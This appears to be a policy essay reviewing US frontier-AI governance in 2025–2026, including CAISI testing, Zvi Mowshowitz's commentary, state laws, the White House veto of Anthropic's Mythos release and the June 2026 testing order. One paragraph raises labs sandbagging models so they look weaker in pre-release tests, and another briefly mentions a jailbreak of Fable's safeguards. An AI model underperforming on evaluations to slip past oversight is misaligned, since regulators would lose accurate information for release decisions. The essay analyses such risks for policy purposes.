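The administration also planned a bigger change, moving three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, described a similar informal arrangement as already in place. Critics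 feared that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The second group has a point, since CAISI's independence had not given it much influence. But test results are useful to outsiders only if outsiders can trust them, which is harder when the testers report to the president's staff and do not publish.

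CAISI also has a role in the administration's voluntary framework for testing models before release. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that the White House had finished the framework in August but had not published it.

The centre still publishes on methods. In October Scale AI released DualChem, a benchmark to help agencies judge the risks of AI in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) described it as the first benchmark from Scale's partnership with CAISSI. On 24 November CAISSI released draft guidance, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on measuring "uplift", meaning how much more a person can do with an AI system's help than without it. The public can comment on the draft until 22 February 2027.

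## How Zvi's January 2025 tests came out

The AI Action Plan gave the first solid evidence of what the administration meant by "human flourishing", the phrase Zvi had chosen to take seriously in January 2025. According to CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI*, Trump's science adviser Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Secretary of State Marco Rubio used the 180 days allowed by the replacement order to write the 23-page plan, which the White House released that July. They wrote that winning the AI race "will usher in a new golden age of human flourishing". Zvi had read the phrase as a promise to keep people alive and in control, but they used it to describe what would follow an American win.

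### "Pretty good"

Zvi had feared a plan that would do harm on balance, and he was relieved enough to title his review *America's AI Action Plan Is Pretty Good*. He liked the proposals for CAISI to lead tests of frontier models for national security risks and for federal agencies to hire leading AI researchers. He was pleasantly surprised to find money for interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and for methods of controlling AI systems. He also praised stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA and tougher enforcement of chip export controls. His usual complaint was that a proposal was too weak. For example, he asked how the government would make sure models were tested before release, and what it would do if the tests found something.

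Two proposals worried Mowshowitz. The first would limit agencies to buying from developers whose models were free of "top-down ideological bias", which he thought could become the Biden administration's mistake in reverse. The accompanying executive order mostly reassured him, since it covers only federal purchases and lets a company comply by disclosing how it instructs its model. He remained worried about the second proposal, which would keep federal AI funding away from states with "burdensome" AI laws.

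The plan never mentions superintelligence, extinction or loss of control. Zvi thought Dean Ball and the others who wrote it were preparing for such dangers as best they could without saying so. He approved of the plan. Lawfare reported that the safety community generally applauded it too, and so did people who want AI development to go as fast as possible. Zvi explained that people worried about AI look at what a government does, while many of the unworried care mostly about the mood.

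Zvi deliberately set the rhetoric aside in his review, though he called it hostile near the end. A commenter named Oliver thought it deserved much more weight. After they talked, Zvi accepted that he should have stressed how terrible he found both the rhetoric and the administration's overall path on AI. He planned to say so in a weekly post, but he left the review unchanged and did not take back his praise for the proposals. Another reader disagreed with the concession, arguing that plenty of people already comment on whether Trump is good or bad, and that Zvi's advantage was working out what a policy requires agencies to do and who could do it well.

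That is sensible advice about how to be useful, but it doesn't fully answer Oliver, because an administration's general direction is also evidence about which proposals it will carry out. Chip exports soon provided an example.

### The chip dispute

In May 2025 the administration scrapped Biden's rule on exporting advanced chips, which had sorted countries into tiers. Zvi (2025), in *Fighting Obvious Nonsense About AI Diffusion*, accused the government of being "determined to lose the AI race in the name of winning" it. He thought Sacks had confused Nvidia's race for market share with the race that matters, the one to superintelligence. Whoever has the computing power wins that race, he argued, so selling chips to the Gulf states or Malaysia, from which they might reach China, gives away the advantage. Zvi, who disclosed that he owned Nvidia shares, added that the company could sell every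 chip it made to safer customers. He accepted that Biden's rule had put some friendly countries in the wrong tier and that a simpler rule might work.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo found it bizarre for someone who opposes the AI race to tell the government that it should at least try to win, and asked whether that would make international cooperation harder. A commenter replied that Zvi was reasoning from his opponents' premises. Anyone who wants America to win should favour export controls, and so should anyone who, like Zvi, wants nobody to build superintelligence soon.

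Two months later the Action Plan promised stricter enforcement, and Zvi wrote "Bravo". By June 2026, Zvi was complaining in *American Government Takes Down Claude* that the government was actively relaxing its controls on chip sales to China. Oliver's way of reading the administration would have been a better guide to its policy on chip controls than the text of the plan was.

### Reporting moves to the states

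The federal requirement to report training runs did not survive, and neither the Action Plan nor the executive order of June 2026 restored it. In his post on that order, *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier*, Zvi quotes Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, as saying that no federal law governs how companies build, test or deploy the most powerful AI systems.

Zvi had written that the country would then need the states "that much more", and two of them acted. Governor Gavin Newsom of California, who had vetoed SB 1047, signed a milder bill, SB 53, in September 2025. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's order, and puts most of its duties on those with over $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks, and a report with each new frontier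 model. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days and send it summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law protects employees who report dangers. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act that December, after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law. The RAISE Act gives companies 72 hours to report an incident.

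In some ways the state laws provide more than the Biden order did. Anyone can read a published framework, whereas the order's reports went to the Commerce Department. The states can also fine companies that break the rules. But neither state requires a company to announce a training run before it starts, or to say where its computing clusters are and who holds the model's weights. California mostly learns about a model when it comes out or when something goes wrong, whereas the federal government would have known about it in advance. California's emergency office also has no classified knowledge of weapons to help it judge what it reads.

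Trump was meanwhile trying to stop states from regulating AI. In his December 2025 order, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence", he directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws the Commerce Department considered onerous. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so California's stayed in force.

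Zvi had made his objections before the order existed. In May 2025, when the House was trying to block enforcement of state AI laws for ten years, he complained that it was offering nothing to replace them. He made the point again in July, writing that people call for one federal standard instead of fifty state ones, and then the federal standard turns out to be that companies may do as they like. But he did not want to protect every state law. He thought it would be great if the administration went after bills on algorithmic discrimination, and worrying if it went after New York's RAISE Act. Pillsbury (2026) describes how the Justice Department intervened in a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI to oppose Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, which is the kind of action Zvi had welcomed.

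### The Mythos veto

The administration changed course in 2026 because of Anthropic's Mythos, a model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic at first gave it only to selected companies, through Project Glasswing, so that defenders could repair their systems before attackers had anything similar. That spring Anthropic wanted to give more companies access, and the White House told it not to. According to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, officials seemed to worry that the model would reach the wrong hands, and that Anthropic did not have enough computing power to serve new customers and the government at once. Anthropic complied, although the officials had no specific authority to block a deployment.

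Sacks had lost his White House post in March, as The Week's *AI* recounts, and the New York Times reported that the White House was considering a formal government review of new models before release. In *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, Zvi saw all this as the result of a failure to prepare. Prior restraint is government power to delay or stop a release. Zvi considers it good and eventually necessary if it covers only the leading labs' largest models and has formal procedures that are hard to abuse. He expected improvised decisions instead, made by officials who had only just understood what the models could do.

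He blamed the earlier fights over regulation. Opponents, he wrote, had treated people who proposed even the first steps as would-be tyrants and had assured everyone that this moment would never come. He argued that the government could have spent those years designing a decent process. He admitted that the proposed thresholds and dates were premature, and that it was plausibly still too early. But with exponential growth "your choices are too early or too late", so a government that waits until a rule is clearly not premature will act too late.

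Improvising makes the usual problems with regulation worse. Companies can't plan, connected firms get early access, and officials gain leverage that invites corruption. Foreign customers also have more reason to avoid American models. The European Union was pressing Anthropic to give key European firms access to Mythos, and Zvi could not tell whether the White House refused for security reasons or to punish the Europeans. He conceded that an orderly system would have all these problems too, but to a lesser degree.

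Zvi proposed working through CAISI and its voluntary agreements. CAISI's tests had carried no consequences so far, but the government could use the results to decide whether to stop a release. Zvi wanted CAISI to test every important model even if nobody gained the power to stop releases, because testing had not noticeably slowed them and would give officials information to use in an emergency.

Critics attacked review more than the argument about preparation. Taylor B of the Abundance Institute, which wants lighter regulation of new technology, argued that pre-approval would slow deployment, raise barriers to new companies and give regulators power that any administration could abuse. The policy writer Neil Chilson agreed with Zvi that informal vetoes can be worse than formal rules, but thought formal review was also a bad idea and very unlikely to happen. Zvi granted most of the drawbacks,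 but replied that letting companies release everything without checking in would have worked only if AI had stopped improving.

One of his readers pointed out that if a dangerous test result can block a release, labs have a strong incentive to sandbag, or make a model look weaker in tests than it is. This problem applies to Zvi's version with CAISI as much as to the White House's. It did not apply to the Biden order's compute threshold, because a model's test answers don't change how much compute was used to train it.

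Zvi's account of the missed opportunity also has a weak point. The Biden order contained no procedure for reviewing releases, so keeping it would not have provided one. When the White House made its decision about Mythos, CAISI already had working agreements and capable staff, but officials still improvised. Better preparation would have helped only if officials had chosen to use it.

### The order of 2 June 2026

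Trump almost did not issue his order. According to Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), the White House invited the leaders of five AI companies to a signing on 21 May, but the plan fell through about three hours beforehand, after some last-minute calls. Trump said he worried the text would be too burdensome, but he signed a very similar one on 2 June.

Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their cyber abilities. Developers can ask whether a model in development will count. They can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", and help officials choose those partners. All of this is voluntary, and under Section 3(c) nothing in the section authorises mandatory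 licensing, preclearance or permitting for new models.

Trump's 2026 order is almost the reverse of Biden's. Biden's threshold was a published number, so a company could work out before training whether the order applied, whereas the 2026 threshold is secret and depends on what the model turns out to be able to do. Biden's order required companies to provide information but gave the government no say over releases. Trump's is voluntary, but it brings the government in just before a release, when a delay is most expensive. It covers only cyber risks, while the reports under Biden's order would have included tests for help with biological weapons.

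Readers disagreed about what the order did. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* presents it as a timid measure and a sign that Mythos had done very little to change the administration's approach. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights thought section 3(c) ruled out an "FDA for AI", while the rest of section 3 set up the framework for one. Zvi thought the order already amounted to a licensing system because no leading lab would dare to stay out. He wrote in *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier* that you will participate "if you know what is good for you".

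Zvi disliked many of the order's details. It gave the NSA the central role he wanted for CAISI, and he expected spies to think first of their own capabilities. The 30-day period could shut out independent testers such as Britain's AI Security Institute. The order also did nothing about models that labs use only internally. He still preferred it to no action, and wanted Congress to turn it into law as soon as possible.

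Ball called the order a small-to-medium mistake. He pointed out that if the threshold is classified, most of the researchers training a model can't know whether it applies to them. He also bet that officials were classifying the process to hide their failure to agree on a better threshold than 10^26 operations. Samuel Hammond was glad the order existed but wanted a civilian agency in charge.

Sacks, who had tried to stop the order, now defended it. He told journalists that cutting the review from 90 days to 30 let labs comply without delaying releases, that only leaps like Mythos would count, and that Trump would never allow an "FDA for AI". Zvi noted that Sacks had never accepted such assurances from anyone else, and asked what would happen under the next president in 2029. Sacks also said he had pushed for the order's ban on mandatory licensing, which Zvi dismissed as language that "does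 exactly nothing". The ban does stop officials from citing this order as their authority for a licence, but within two weeks they had found a different authority.

### Releases by negotiation

On Friday 12 June the Commerce Department placed Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls. Fable was the version of Mythos with safeguards, and Anthropic had released it to the public that Tuesday. The directive barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no way to check its customers' citizenship, so it switched the models off for everyone.

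The two sides gave different reasons. According to Sacks, whose account Zvi reprints, a trusted partner had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards, and Anthropic refused either to fix it or to withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique had found only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. It supported letting the government block unsafe releases, but under a statute with a fair and transparent process. Zvi did not claim to know who was right about the facts, but he thought the government's method was deeply terrible either way, even allowing for how little relevant state capacity it had. He attributed the method to malice, a deep misunderstanding of how jailbreaks work, or both.

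Some people enjoyed the irony of a company that had asked for regulation getting it. Zvi compared this to telling someone who had complained of a cold house that they could not object when it burned down. Adam Thierer, who had expected Biden's voluntary guidelines to become backdoor regulation, was consistent in calling the directive "truly outrageous". Ball accused the investor Marc Andreessen of inconsistency, saying he had called Biden's reporting duty an existential threat to American AI and now approved of export controls on American models.

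The administration next asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, which Sam Altman told employees was "not our preferred long term model" (Axios, *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). On 26 June OpenAI opened the model only to approved customers. Hours later, Anthropic announced that it had permission for a limited release of its strongest cyber model (Broadband Breakfast, *OpenAI and Anthropic Limit New AI Models to Trump-Approved Customers*, 2026). GPT-5.6 got clearance for a general launch in early July, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described companies and government negotiating access "case-by-case, in real time".

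Such delays cost far more than filling in a report. Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), explains that a lab earns back much of a model's training cost in its first few months on the market, before competitors catch up, so every week of waiting shortens that period. Critics warned in 2023 that reporting would grow into control over releases, and the government did gain that control, but by other means and after the reporting requirement was gone.

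The framework the June order called for was supposed to replace this bargaining with a procedure. Officials showed companies a draft on 4 August, and Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reported that they had no plans to show it to anyone else. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) revealed one exemption. In mid-October, Conner (2026) still could not establish in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers, or whether participating companies may share their models with foreign governments. Zvi had written in June that the more secretive the tests and decisions were, the more concerned people should be.

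Congress has not passed the statute that Zvi, Ball and Anthropic all wanted. Trahan's plan, which Zvi quotes in *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier*, would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, follow them and submit to outside audits. Federal and state regulators would enforce the rules. This goes well beyond the Biden order's reporting requirement. Pillsbury describes a bipartisan discussion draft from the week of the June order that would create a federal framework and temporarily override some state AI laws. Even Senator Ted Cruz said after the signing that it was now Congress's turn to address catastrophic risk.

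### Looking back at the Biden order

Zvi has rarely returned to the Biden order. His clearest comment is a brief passage in *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier*, where he writes that the country had its chance to regulate frontier models in ways that were hard to abuse, and that this "window is closed now". His examples are SB 1047 and "the frontier parts of the Biden EO", and he adds in brackets that the order "also contained some woke nonsense".

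So he still thinks part of the order was overreach, but not the part about frontier models. This matches his advice to the incoming administration in November 2024. It is also consistent with his review of the Action Plan, where he was happy for the government to delete language on diversity, misinformation and climate change.

The sentence does not show how much the order achieved while it was in force. Zvi also does not go as far as saying that the revocation led to the improvised vetoes of 2026, though a reader could take the sentence that way. His complaint is about a whole period in which the government could have written careful rules, and the governor of California ended one of his two examples before Trump took office. He also doesn't say whether a report to the Commerce Department on the training of Mythos would have changed what the White House did about Mythos.
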